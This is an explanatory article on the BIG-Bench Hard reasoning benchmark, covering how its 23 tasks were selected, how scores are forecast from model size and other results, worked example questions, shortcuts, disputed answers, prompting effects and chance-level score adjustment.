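# BIG-Bench Hard reasoning subtasks as a test bed for predicting language-model capabilities

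## What BIG-Bench Hard is and what can be predicted with it

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a benchmark of 23 tasks for testing language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting one word after another. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected the tasks in 2022 from a larger collection, BIG-bench, keeping only those on which no language model had yet outscored the average human rater. The questions are fixed and have agreed answers, so anyone can run a model on them and count how many it gets right. They include evaluating a logical formula, working out a date, and judging whether a remark is sarcastic.

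Researchers use BBH to study how well they can predict what a model will be able to do, as well as to rank models. It is convenient for this because its tasks are varied and thousands of models have scores on them. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 of the tasks. The scores come from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table on the Hugging Face website whose organisers ran every model through the same tests.

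### From BIG-bench to BBH

BIG-bench is short for Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark. According to Kearns, 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks to it, on subjects from biology and physics to social bias. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) note in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* that the project aimed to probe language models and extrapolate their future capabilities.

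A collection with that many contributors is uneven. Some tasks had only the minimum number of examples that the organisers would accept, and others had no suitable human score to compare with, as *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) points out. Suzgun and colleagues therefore filtered it. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, list the rules. A task dropped out if

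- it had more than three subtasks;
- it had fewer than 103 examples;
- it had no baseline from human raters;
- its scoring used anything other than multiple choice or exact match, in which the model's answer must be identical to the stored one;
- the best model on record had beaten the average human rater.

Twenty-three tasks remained. (Researchers usually call these 23 the "subtasks" of BBH, which is a different use of the word from the one in the first rule.)

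The first four rules are routine, but they remove many tasks. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* applied a similar filter to build a different subset and gives the count at each step. Of 212 BIG-bench tasks, 170 came as plain lists of questions and answers, without a program to run. Dropping tasks with more than one subtask left 127, and dropping those with fewer than 150 examples left 74. The human-baseline rule then removed seven tasks and the scoring rule ten, leaving 57. The thresholds differ from BBH's, so the numbers do not carry over, but the rule on number of examples removed the most tasks there. That rule also matters for forecasting, because no forecast of a score can reliably be closer than the score's chance variation. A model that gets half the answers right on average will typically land about five percentage points off by chance on 100 questions and about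 three points off on 250.

The fifth rule gives BBH its name, and "hard" here means hard for the models of 2022 under one style of prompting. The rule was based on results from models including GPT-3, PaLM and other Google systems, which answered without first writing out any reasoning. When Suzgun and colleagues let the OpenAI model Codex reason in writing before it answered, it scored higher than the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

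### An unrepresentative sample

BBH deliberately leaves out tasks that models already did well on in 2022, so it is not a representative sample of what language models can do, or even of BIG-bench. Its average score does not measure average ability, and a pattern that holds across its tasks may not hold across tasks in general. The selection probably also affects the shape of the growth curves. Tasks on which small models improved early had a good chance of passing the human average before 2022 and being excluded, so the remaining tasks should tend to be ones on which models improve late.

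The same worry arose earlier about benchmarks built by running a model on a pool of questions and keeping the ones it gets wrong. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) objects that this can remove skills that a task requires but the filtering model has already mastered, which leaves a narrower test and less reason to think it measures the ability it is named after. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that such filtering makes tests harder, especially when the filtering model is stronger, but also selects too many questions on which human annotators disagree. That last problem should be milder in BBH, because Suzgun and colleagues filtered whole tasks and compared models with people. Ambiguous questions lower the human average too, so a task full of them is easier for a model to beat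 people on and more likely to be dropped.

Ye and colleagues tried to predict a model's scores on the rest of BIG-bench from its scores on a few tasks, and found that 16 randomly chosen tasks worked about as well as BBH's 24 entries. They note that BBH wasn't designed for this purpose. The result is evidence against treating BBH as a summary of general ability, but not against using it as a set of hard tasks.

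BIG-Bench Hard also leaves out most tasks that call for longer free writing, because it only includes tasks scored by multiple choice or exact match. Researchers contributed tasks to BIG-bench because they found them interesting, so the tasks aren't a sample of everyday use.

Benchmark builders still select tasks this way. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a test of AI agents, ran three leading models on each task, three times in each of two software set-ups, and kept a task only if at most 6 of the 18 attempts succeeded. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models scored too high for the test to separate them, and kept only the hardest groups of tasks. Both are sensible ways to build a test that isn't already too easy when it is released, but anyone who forecasts from the results takes on the same bias as with BBH.

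### Why the counts differ

Papers disagree about how many tasks BBH has, mostly because they count different things. The suite has 23 tasks but comes as 27 data files, because two of the tasks, Logical deduction and Tracking shuffled objects, each have separate files for three, five and seven objects. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (Gunasekara and Ratnayake, 2025) accordingly describes BBH as 27 tasks.

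The usual total of 6,511 questions is the sum of 27 files, three with 187, 178 and 146 questions and the other 24 with 250 each. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) lists the same sizes except for Sports understanding, where it has 248, so its total is 6,509. Some descriptions, including *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, combine "23 tasks" with "250 examples per task", which would come to only 5,750.

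Ye and colleagues arrived at 24 entries by treating every subtask in BIG-bench as a separate item and removing several under general rules against items with fewer than 100 examples or a score of zero for every model. Kearns has 19 tasks because the leaderboard did not report four (Dyck languages, Multi-step arithmetic, Salient translation error detection and Word sorting) for all models. He merged the three versions of each split task back into one, so his 19 tasks still hold 5,511 questions. He also left out 181 of the leaderboard's 4,576 models because their results were incomplete, after checking that the gaps had no visible relation to size, date or performance.

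### The terms of a forecast

The simplest forecasts are based on model size, which is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and it depends on both model size and the amount of text. If two models each have 8 billion parameters and one trains on ten times as much text, that model uses about ten times the compute. Compute is more informative than size, but developers often don't disclose it, so many studies use size instead. Both quantities vary widely (the models on the leaderboard range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters), so researchers use their logarithms, which makes each tenfold increase count as an equal step.

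Scores cannot rise in a straight line forever, because they stop at 100%. At the other end a model that guesses on a two-option question is still right half the time. The usual choice is therefore a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that leaves this chance floor slowly, climbs, and flattens out near the top. Owen, in a 2024 study that Kearns summarises, found it the most accurate form for relating benchmark scores to training compute. Kearns writes it in this way:

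score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

Here x is the logarithm of model size, c is the chance floor, b is the value of x at which the curve is halfway between the floor and 100%, and a sets how steep the curve is.

This example uses an invented subtask with two options, so c is 50%, and three invented models. Here x is the base-10 logarithm of a model's size in billions of parameters, a is 2 and b is 1.

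| Model size | Actual score | Score on the curve | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 60% | 56% | 16 |
| 10 billion | 71% | 75% | 16 |
| 100 billion | 94% | 94% | 0 |

The mean squared error is the average of the last column, about 10.7. Its square root, 3.3 percentage points, gives the typical size of an error. R² compares the squared errors with how much the actual scores vary. The three actual scores average 75%, and their squared distances from that average add up to 602. The squared errors add up to 32, so R² is 1 − 32/602, or about 0.95, which means the curve accounts for about 95% of the variation.

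Ye and colleagues warn that the two measures can disagree. Suppose the same models scored 52%, 50% and 54% on another subtask, and someone's predictions were off by 3, 3 and 0 points. The mean squared error is only 6, better than before, but R² is −1.25, which means that predicting the average score for every model would have been more accurate. The mean squared error can be small just because the scores vary little, as they do here.

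Neither number shows whether the curve can forecast, because both are computed on the models used to fit it. Testing that requires hiding some results and predicting them. When the hidden results belong to the stronger models, the test is called a back-test. In the first example, we can hide the largest model and fit a new curve to the other two, with the floor still at 50%. The curve passes through both points exactly, so its error on them is zero. Extended to 100 billion parameters, it predicts 84%, ten points below the real score.

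### Three predictions

Studies that claim to predict BBH scores do at least three different things, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

One kind of prediction estimates a subtask score from model size. It requires no test results from the model, which in principle need not exist yet. It would help someone decide how large a model to train or pay for to reach a given standard on a given kind of task. Size is a mediocre predictor, however. When Kearns fitted a logistic curve to each of his 19 subtasks, R² ranged from 0.12 for Web of lies to 0.52 for Ruin names, so size left about half of the variation unexplained even in the best case.

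Predicting a stronger model's score from weaker models is a separate problem, because the answer lies outside the range of the data. Developers and regulators need such forecasts to have safeguards ready before a capability arrives, but this is also where forecasts fail most visibly. Kearns fitted on the lowest 80% of scores for each subtask and predicted the top 20%, so "stronger" here means higher-scoring on that subtask, not necessarily larger or newer. With model size as the only input, the average mean squared error roughly doubled, from 1.70 on the scores used for fitting to 3.56 on the hidden ones. He computed these errors on a mathematically stretched scale, so they are not percentage points. Nearly two thirds of the increase comes from a single subtask, Temporal sequences, so the typical increase is smaller than the average suggests.

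The third exercise predicts a model's score on one subtask from its results on other evaluations, so it works only for models that have already been trained and tested on something. A developer can use the forecast to skip evaluations whose outcome is nearly certain and focus on those that are hard to predict. A user whose task has not been tested can use it to make a first choice among available models.

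Ye and colleagues show how much the accuracy of predictions depends on which results are being predicted. They had 56,143 results from six families of models on 313 BIG-bench subtasks, of which BBH is a small part, and trained a small neural network to predict scores from the model's family and size, the subtask, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When they hid results at random, R² was above 0.95. This test is easy because the training data could include a model's scores on a subtask with one and three worked examples, leaving the network to predict only the score with two. It matches none of the three kinds of prediction. When they hid the results of a group of model families on a group of subtasks, the network had to rely on those families' results on other subtasks, and R² fell to 0.86. This test is close to the third kind of prediction. R² was 0.70 when they hid the largest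 GPT-3 model and 0.15 when they instead hid the largest PaLM model.

Studies can also combine these kinds of prediction. Kearns's main experiment estimates a model's abilities from 18 subtasks and uses them to predict its score on the nineteenth. The relation between abilities and score is fitted on the lower-scoring models and tested on the higher-scoring ones. Prediction error can therefore come from a weak relation between the subtasks or from a relation that changes as models improve, and the error figure alone does not show which.

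## What the subtasks ask a model to do

How well one subtask predicts another depends partly on whether both require the same abilities. The questions are short plain-text puzzles, about 700 characters long on average. The table below paraphrases the descriptions by Suzgun and colleagues, which are reprinted in *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025). *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) lists twelve of the subtasks as language tasks and eleven as algorithmic.

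| Subtask | Type | What it asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal judgement | Language | Say how a typical person would answer a question about cause or intention in a short story |
| Date understanding | Language | Work out a date from a few sentences |
| Disambiguation QA | Language | Say whom or what a pronoun refers to, or that it is ambiguous |
| Formal fallacies | Language | Judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises |
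| Hyperbaton | Language | Pick the phrase whose adjectives are in the correct order |
| Movie recommendation | Language | Pick the film most similar to a given list of films |
| Penguins in a table | Language | Answer a question about a small table of penguins |
| Reasoning about colored objects | Language | Answer a question about the colours of objects on a surface |
| Ruin names | Language | Pick the small edit that makes the name of a film, artist or band funny |
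| Salient translation error detection | Language | Name the type of error in an English translation of a German sentence |
| Snarks | Language | Pick the sarcastic one of two nearly identical sentences |
| Sports understanding | Language | Judge whether a made-up sentence about sport is plausible |
| Boolean expressions | Algorithmic | Evaluate a formula made of True, False, and, or, not |
| Dyck languages | Algorithmic | Close the open brackets in a sequence in the right order |
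| Geometric shapes | Algorithmic | Name the shape that a line of drawing code produces |
| Logical deduction | Algorithmic | Work out the order of several objects from clues |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Algorithmic | Calculate the value of a nested expression |
| Navigate | Algorithmic | Judge whether a series of moves leads back to the start |
| Object counting | Algorithmic | Count the items of one kind in a list of possessions |
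| Temporal sequences | Algorithmic | Find when in the day a person was free |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Algorithmic | Say who holds what after a series of swaps |
| Web of lies | Algorithmic | Decide whether the last person in a chain tells the truth |
| Word sorting | Algorithmic | Put a list of words in alphabetical order |

### Five subtasks worked through

The examples here are invented, but they follow the form of the real questions.

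Web of lies describes people who either lie or tell the truth. A question might read, "Nora lies. Tom says Nora tells the truth. Priya says Tom lies. Omar says Priya tells the truth. Dana says Omar lies. Does Dana tell the truth?" Since Nora lies, Tom's statement is false, so Tom lies too. Priya is therefore right about Tom, Omar is right about Priya, and Dana is wrong about Omar, so the answer is no. Each step is easy but depends on the one before, and a single error reverses the answer. A second error reverses it again, so a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

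In Tracking shuffled objects, Ana has an atlas, Ben has a cookbook and Cleo has a novel. Ana and Ben swap, then Ben and Cleo, then Ana and Cleo. What does Cleo have at the end? The safest method is to write down everyone's book after each swap:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | atlas | cookbook | novel |
| After Ana and Ben swap | cookbook | atlas | novel |
| After Ben and Cleo swap | cookbook | novel | atlas |
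| After Ana and Cleo swap | atlas | novel | cookbook |

Cleo has the cookbook.

In a Temporal sequences question, the model might have to work out when Leo could have gone to the library. He woke up at 8am, and people saw him at the gym from 8am to 10am, at the bank from 10am to 11am and in a café from 1pm to 4pm. The library was closed after 4pm. The options are 8am to 10am, 10am to 11am, 11am to 1pm and 1pm to 4pm. The answer is 11am to 1pm, the only time before the library closed when nobody saw him somewhere else.

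Ruin names is quite different, because a model has to pick the humorous edit of a name rather than calculate anything. For "the godfather", the options are "the godfathert", "the gokfather", "the codfather" and "the godfathers". The model has to know the film, notice that "godfathert" and "gokfather" aren't words, and recognize that replacing a god with a fish is funnier than making the title plural.

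The geometric shapes subtask asks a model to name the shape drawn by a path in SVG, a text format for drawings. In a path, M moves the pen to a point and L draws a straight line to the next one. For example, "M 0,0 L 4,0 L 4,3 L 0,0" draws lines from (0,0) to (4,0), then to (4,3), and back to (0,0), which makes a triangle.

### Algorithmic and language tasks

Cohen and Cohen explain the division by what it would take to automate each task. An algorithmic task needs only simple rules to extract the facts from the question, followed by an algorithm. A language task may follow an equally simple plan, but some step needs knowledge or judgement that is hard to write as a rule. In sports understanding, for example, a model can judge whether a sentence about a player is plausible by identifying the player's sport and the sport the action belongs to, then comparing the two. The comparison is trivial,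 but the first two steps have to work for any athlete and any phrase.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) roughly tested this in *Chain of Code*. They had text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, write a program for each question, ran it in Python, and counted it as a failure if it would not run. The programs averaged 80% on the algorithmic tasks and 18% on the language tasks.

The boundary between language and algorithmic tasks is blurred, however. Programs got 88% on Penguins in a table, 64% on Reasoning about colored objects and 59% on Date understanding, which are all classed as language tasks. They got zero on Navigate and Logical deduction, which are classed as algorithmic. Both are easy to program, so the zeros probably come from the kind of example program Li and colleagues showed the model. Object counting is also classed as algorithmic, although it requires knowing that a plum is a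 fruit and a clarinet isn't.

A finer division may be more useful for deciding which subtasks should predict each other. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* separates tasks that need world knowledge from those that need an understanding of language, and puts Salient translation error detection, the only multilingual task, in a group of its own. Finer still, eleven skills cover the whole table:

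- understanding time
- understanding space and geometry
- understanding causes
- understanding humour
- common sense
- deductive logic
- deduction that relies on knowledge of the world
- knowledge of language
- counting and filtering
- data structures and algorithms
- arithmetic

Many tasks need several of these. All such groupings come from reading the questions, and models' scores need not follow them.

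### How much of it is multi-step reasoning?

The research group Epoch AI describes BBH as a test of multi-step reasoning that rewards models for planning and chaining intermediate steps. That description fits Web of lies well but Snarks poorly. In a typical pair of Snarks sentences, quoted by Kearns, having interests and researching them is either "a huge waste" or "a huge deal", and someone who understands the tone sees at once which sentence is sarcastic.

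One way to test the label is to compare direct answering, in which a model gives its answer immediately, with chain of thought, in which it writes out its reasoning first. If a task needs many steps, writing them down should help. Li and colleagues report both for text-davinci-003:

| Subtask | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web of lies | 54% | 100% |
| Object counting | 30% | 82% |
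| Tracking shuffled objects | 25% | 72% |
| Navigate | 58% | 94% |
| Temporal sequences | 38% | 60% |
| Geometric shapes | 48% | 66% |
| Hyperbaton | 63% | 64% |
| Snarks | 70% | 71% |
| Movie recommendation | 85% | 81% |
| Ruin names | 76% | 70% |

Written reasoning made a large difference to the top six tasks and little or none to the other four. With at most 250 questions per task, the changes in those four could easily be due to chance.

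A weakness of the test is that reasoning may also fail to help when a model can't carry out the steps. On Formal fallacies, which clearly requires logical steps, the same model scored 56% both ways. Hyperbaton is a similar case. Li and colleagues also tried a method in which the model writes a program and supplies the result of any line that Python can't run. For Hyperbaton, the program lists the usual English order of adjectives (opinion, size, age, shape, colour, origin, material, purpose), has the model label each adjective with its type, and chooses the phrase with more neighbouring pairs in the right order. This raised the score to 98%.

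Cohen and Cohen found something similar with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They rewrote the worked examples in the prompt so that each step had a name and a marked input and output, and the score on Hyperbaton rose from 86% to 98%. So Hyperbaton can be broken into useful steps, at least when a phrase contains several adjectives, but an ordinary chain of thought doesn't necessarily include them. Some questions have only two adjectives, as in "terrible rubber ship", and need just one comparison.

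The case against the label is stronger for the other three tasks. Li and colleagues' program method, which breaks a problem into steps, scored 76% on Snarks and 80% on Movie recommendation, close to direct answering. On Ruin names, which asks the model to recognise a joke, it scored 55%, 21 points below direct answering. Cohen and Cohen's more explicit steps made no statistically significant difference to any of the three.

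Even the tasks that need several steps need only a few. The examples above take three to five, and BBH makes questions longer mainly by adding objects. On Logical deduction, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat got 74% right with three objects, 50% with five and 41% with seven, according to *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models*. Lucky guesses are less likely with more objects, but that explains only part of the fall.

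A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat a rise in the average BBH score as a rise in multi-step reasoning, since it could come from knowing more about films or recognizing sarcasm better. We also can't tell from the number of steps in a task how closely its scores follow model size. In Kearns's data, size predicts scores best on Ruin names and worst on Web of lies.

### Shortcuts

Several of the tasks have shortcuts, although Epoch AI also describes the problems as crafted to avoid them. In Geometric shapes, three line commands always mean a triangle. The question that Kearns quotes has eight line commands, and its answer is an octagon. A model can name many of the shapes by counting the letter L, without working out where any of the lines go. Counting alone can't distinguish a kite from a rectangle, since both have four sides. It would also fail on "M 0,0 L 4,0 L 4,3 L 8,3", which draws an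 open zigzag with three lines, but that doesn't lower a model's score if the test contains no such questions.

The temporal sequences subtask has a cruder shortcut. In the real questions that Kearns and *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* quote, every wrong option repeats the exact times of a sighting. A model can answer these by picking the one option that doesn't match a sighting, without understanding what it means to be free at a certain time.

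A model can solve Web of lies by counting how often the word "lies" occurs before the final question. The last person tells the truth if the count is even and lies if it is odd, as in the example about Dana. This method is logically sound for any chain in which each person talks about the one before, but it would fail if the question included people outside the chain.

A model may not use a shortcut even when one exists. With chain of thought, Claude Sonnet got 100% on Web of lies and Temporal sequences in Cohen and Cohen's tests, but only 53% on Geometric shapes. It would probably have scored higher on Geometric shapes if it had counted the line commands. Li and colleagues' Python programs got 100% on that task, and the model could use much the same program for every question.

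One subtask's score can be a poor guide to another's, because models can reach the same score by different methods. Suppose two models both score 95% on Geometric shapes, one by following the coordinates and the other by counting the L commands. Following coordinates should also help with Navigate, which requires keeping track of a position, but counting L commands should not. A forecast of Navigate based on Geometric shapes would still be the same for both models. Shortcuts can also make a model's later scores harder to forecast, because a model that learns to count L commands during training can jump from a low score to a high one without getting any better at geometry.

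A model's chain of thought may not show which method it used. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the worked examples in BBH prompts so that the reasoning was nonsense but still ended in the right answer. One example simplified a logical formula on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. Codex scored almost as well on average with these prompts as with valid ones, and better than when it answered directly. This result concerns the reasoning in the prompts, and Codex may still have reasoned correctly about the new questions. But it makes a gain from chain-of-thought prompting weak evidence that the model has learned a valid method from the examples.

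### Wrong and disputed answers

A model can also lose marks because the stored answer is wrong or the question has no clear answer. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) checked 600 questions, 200 each from Object counting, Logical deduction and Navigate. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand those that at least one model got wrong. They removed nine questions, or 1.5%, as badly written, and found no wrong stored answers. There could be more faults, because this method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the stored answer.

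Some of the disagreements were model errors. In one Logical deduction question, a minivan is older than a tractor and is the second-newest of three vehicles, so the tractor must be the newest. Seven models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, chose the motorcycle.

These counts are weak evidence about the rest of BBH. All three tasks are algorithmic, and Vendrow and colleagues think they have few errors because programs generated the questions. They also checked reading-comprehension tests and found problems with up to 30% of questions. They did not check any of BBH's language tasks, where disputes seem more likely.

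Some questions have debatable answers or faulty options. In a copy of the original BIG-bench data on Hugging Face, a Ruin names question about "the dark knight rises" offers both "the bark knight rises" and "the dork knight rises". Both change one letter and produce a real word, but only "dork" counts as correct. Kearns quotes a Disambiguation QA question with the sentence "The chief told the counselor that they took the day off." The stored answer is that the chief took the day off, although a reader could reasonably call it ambiguous. He also quotes a Movie recommendation question in which one film title, *Tetsuo, the Ironman*, is split into two options. This fault is harmless because the right answer is *The Princess Bride*, but it shows that nobody checked every question closely.

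Human scores can't replace the missing audits. Li and colleagues list an average of 61% for human raters on Movie recommendation and 90% for the best rater, which might suggest that some of the answers are debatable or just that the raters hadn't seen the films. On Multi-step arithmetic, the average rater got 10% and the best got 25%, even though the answers are hardly a matter of opinion.

An error rate of 1.5% makes little difference to most forecasts. It matters more near the top of the scale, because a forecast curve that rises towards 100% will be too high if a few questions have no defensible answer. The effect would be much larger if one of the language tasks had disputed answers to 10% of its questions. A model might even score higher on that task by learning the question writers' preferences.

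Schaeffer and colleagues also found errors in the worked examples in BBH's prompts for at least three tasks, and the BBH team confirmed them. In Multi-step arithmetic, −41 became −61 halfway through a calculation that still ended with the right result, 123. In Navigate, one step gave the wrong position, and in Web of lies, a name changed from Vina to Vine. These errors probably had little effect on scores, since Codex did well even with deliberately invalid reasoning.

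### What BBH leaves out

Every question in BBH has one short correct answer because of the selection rule on scoring. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *BBH*, a ready-made version of the test, lists 17 of the 27 data files as multiple choice and six as a choice between two answers, such as yes and no. The other four have open answers but require only a number, a sorted list of words or some closing brackets. BBH scores therefore give no direct evidence of how well a model does open-ended work.

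The questions are also far shorter than the material people often give to models. A model that can work out when one person was free during a day may still lose track of details in a long contract or a large body of code. Everything the model needs to answer is either in the question or in general knowledge, so it never has to search for information, use a tool, ask what the user meant or recover from a mistake made an hour earlier. Real problems tend to include a lot of irrelevant material, whereas nearly every sentence in a Web of lies question matters.

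None of the tasks measures safety, such as whether a model refuses to help with an attack, deceives its users or behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. Causal judgement comes closest, because some of its stories involve harm and blame. In one that Kearns quotes, a man tries to shoot his neighbour, his hand slips, and the bullet bounces off a boulder and hits the neighbour anyway. The question is whether a typical person would say the man shot his neighbour intentionally, and a model can answer that correctly regardless of how it would act itself.

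## Turning answers into comparable scores

A BBH score depends on the test procedure as well as the model. The tester decides whether the model may reason in writing before it answers, how many worked examples go into the prompt, how software extracts the answer from the model's output, and whether to correct the score for lucky guesses. These choices can move a score by tens of points, so a forecast based on scores from one procedure may fail for scores from another.

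### Written reasoning and worked examples

The clearest evidence of these effects on BBH comes from models from 2022 and 2023, which are long out of date. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the 2022 results and found that chain of thought helped Codex more than it helped InstructGPT or PaLM. Most of Codex's gain came from the algorithmic tasks, while on language tasks it gained little or did worse.

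Xu, Banburski-Fahey and Jojic (2024), in *Reprompting*, tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT on five subtasks with several kinds of prompt:

| Subtask | Written reasoning, no examples | 20 examples without reasoning | Handwritten examples with reasoning | Examples with reasoning found by search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical deduction | 35% | 46% | 63% | 66% |
| Geometric shapes | 14% | 20% | 58% | 73% |
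| Object counting | 52% | 47% | 96% | 97% |
| Penguins in a table | 51% | 60% | 67% | 86% |
| Temporal sequences | 38% | 41% | 67% | 93% |

For the last column, ChatGPT wrote solutions to 20 practice questions. A program then repeatedly put a few of these solutions into the prompt for another practice question and discarded nearly all the new solutions that led to a wrong answer.

Even when allowed to reason, ChatGPT did little better than blind guessing on Geometric shapes without examples, although some of its errors may have been answers in the wrong format. The content of the examples mattered more than their number. The BBH team's handwritten prompts had only three examples per task, but they beat 20 plain question-and-answer pairs on all five subtasks. These five are not typical of the whole suite. Xu and colleagues report that chain of thought brings little or no consistent improvement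 on Formal fallacies, Movie recommendation and Word sorting.

The best prompt also differs from model to model. On Temporal sequences, the best of the three 2022 models scored 97% and ChatGPT scored 67% with the same handwritten examples. InstructGPT scored 28% there when the search started from its own solutions and 99% when it started from ChatGPT's. A forecaster who saw only the 28% score would conclude that InstructGPT was barely better than chance.

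It is less clear what a model learns from the examples, since Codex did almost as well with invalid ones written by Schaeffer and colleagues as with valid ones. One invalid example stated that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. The result is an average over all 23 tasks, and no kind of prompt was best on every task. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote each invalid example once, without trying to improve it, so other invalid examples might have worked better.

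They conclude that valid reasoning in the prompt is not the main cause of the gains. That seems right for Codex, the only model they tested, but the invalid examples were still partly correct. The one for Boolean expressions gave the correct order of operations, simplified the formula in stages and ended with the right answer. A model could learn from it to break up the problem and to finish with an answer in the expected form. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the content of the examples is unimportant.

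Testers usually describe a prompt by its number of examples, or "shots", and the standard number for BBH is three. Prompts with the same number of shots can still differ in important ways. EvalScope, an open-source testing toolkit, and the OpenLLM Leaderboard both use three examples by default, but only EvalScope's examples contain reasoning for the model to imitate.

### Reading off the answer

One of two common ways to find out what a model answered is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the listed options and record the most probable one. The model doesn't need to write anything, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. For example, if a model assigns 90% to the start of an explanation after a Snarks question, 4% to "(B)" and 2% to "(A)", the software records B. This method always yields an answer, even from a small model that can't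 follow instructions, but it leaves no room for written reasoning.

The alternative is to let the model write a response and then search it for the answer. EvalScope looks for the answer after the words "So the answer is". A model that reasons correctly but words its conclusion differently can be marked wrong.

Hugging Face had a similar problem with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions in the first version of its leaderboard. The software cut off each answer at a colon, which penalised wordy models. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the post that launched the second version, some models that had scored zero on GSM8K for this reason got decent scores on a harder mathematics test.

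Even multiple-choice scores can differ between implementations of the same test. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that Meta's LLaMA model scored significantly lower on the leaderboard's version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than in Meta's paper. The leaderboard runs its tests with the Evaluation Harness, free software whose developers warn in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) that results often depend on unreported implementation details.

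### The chance floor

The chance floor, the average score from guessing, is high for much of BBH. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to the suite, notes that eight of the 23 tasks have only two answer options and another five tasks have at most five options.

A simple correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. If the chance floor is c, its score will be k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives

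adjusted score = (score − c) / (1 − c)

This puts blind guessing at zero and a perfect score at 100%. The correction is rough, because a model that can rule out some of the options does better than a blind guess without knowing the answer. But it shows how much the meaning of a score of 60% varies:

| Subtask | Options | Chance floor | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web of lies | 2 | 50% | 20% |
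| Disambiguation QA | 3 | 33% | 40% |
| Penguins in a table | 5 | 20% | 50% |
| Reasoning about colored objects | 18 | 6% | 58% |

An average of 60% is ambiguous too. Suppose one model scores 50% on Web of lies and 70% on Reasoning about colored objects, while another scores 70% and 50%, so both average 60%. After adjustment, the first model averages 34%, because its Web of lies score is at chance level and becomes zero, and the second averages 44%.

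One divided by the number of options only approximates the floor. If "no" is the correct answer to 55% of the questions in a yes-or-no subtask, a model that always answers "no" scores 55% without understanding anything. When software searches a model's written text for the answer, a model that guesses can score well below the floor, because the software may fail to read some of its guesses.

The number of options can be uncertain. Hugging Face lists six for Ruin names, which implies a floor of 16.7%, but the sample question that Kearns prints has four. A model that guesses on four-option questions will get 25%, which the formula converts to an adjusted score of 10%. Object counting has no printed options. For the leaderboard, Hugging Face supplied a list of 19 numbers, including zero, and the software picks the most probable one.

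### Subtasks that mix different numbers of options

Logical deduction and Tracking shuffled objects each have equal numbers of questions with three, five and seven options. A model that guesses at random will get on average 33.3%, 20% and 14.3% of these right, so the floor for each subtask is the mean of the three, 22.5%.

Kearns merges the versions and defines the floor as one divided by the number of options. His table lists seven options for both subtasks, which gives a floor of 14.3%, about eight points too low. With that floor, a model that guesses at random on Logical deduction gets a score of about 10% after adjusting for chance, instead of zero.

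The error is smaller for better models but does not disappear. Llama 2 13B Chat scored 74% with three objects, 50% with five and 41% with seven. Adjusting each score separately gives 61%, 38% and 31%, which average 43%. Averaging the raw scores first gives 55%, which becomes 42% after adjustment with the correct floor and 47.5% with a floor of 14.3%. From three objects to seven, the raw score falls 33 points and the adjusted score falls 30, so guessing explains only about 3 points of the drop.

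This mistake probably doesn't affect Kearns's main conclusions much, because it applies to only two of his 19 subtasks. It could still distort comparisons between those two and the others, particularly among weak models.

Other tests on the leaderboard have the same problem. About 17% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, have fewer than ten options, but the leaderboard used a floor of 10% throughout. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, ekurtic proposed calculating the floor for each question, which would also solve the problem for BBH. In another thread, *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, recojt asked about a reasoning test whose questions have between two and five options, and staff replied that they assumed five for all.

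### Sampling error

The questions in a subtask are a small sample of the questions its authors could have written, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points on 250 questions and 3.7 points on the 178 questions of Snarks. About 95% of the time, the score will be within two standard errors of the model's true accuracy on questions of that kind. Running the same questions again doesn't reveal this error. If the software picks the most probable option, the second score will be almost identical to the first.

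Adjusting for chance increases the standard error because it stretches the scale. A model that scores 60% on Web of lies has a standard error of 3.1 points, so its true accuracy is probably between 54% and 66%. After adjustment, the score is 20% and the range is 8% to 32%. With 18 options, as in Reasoning about colored objects, the adjustment barely widens the range.

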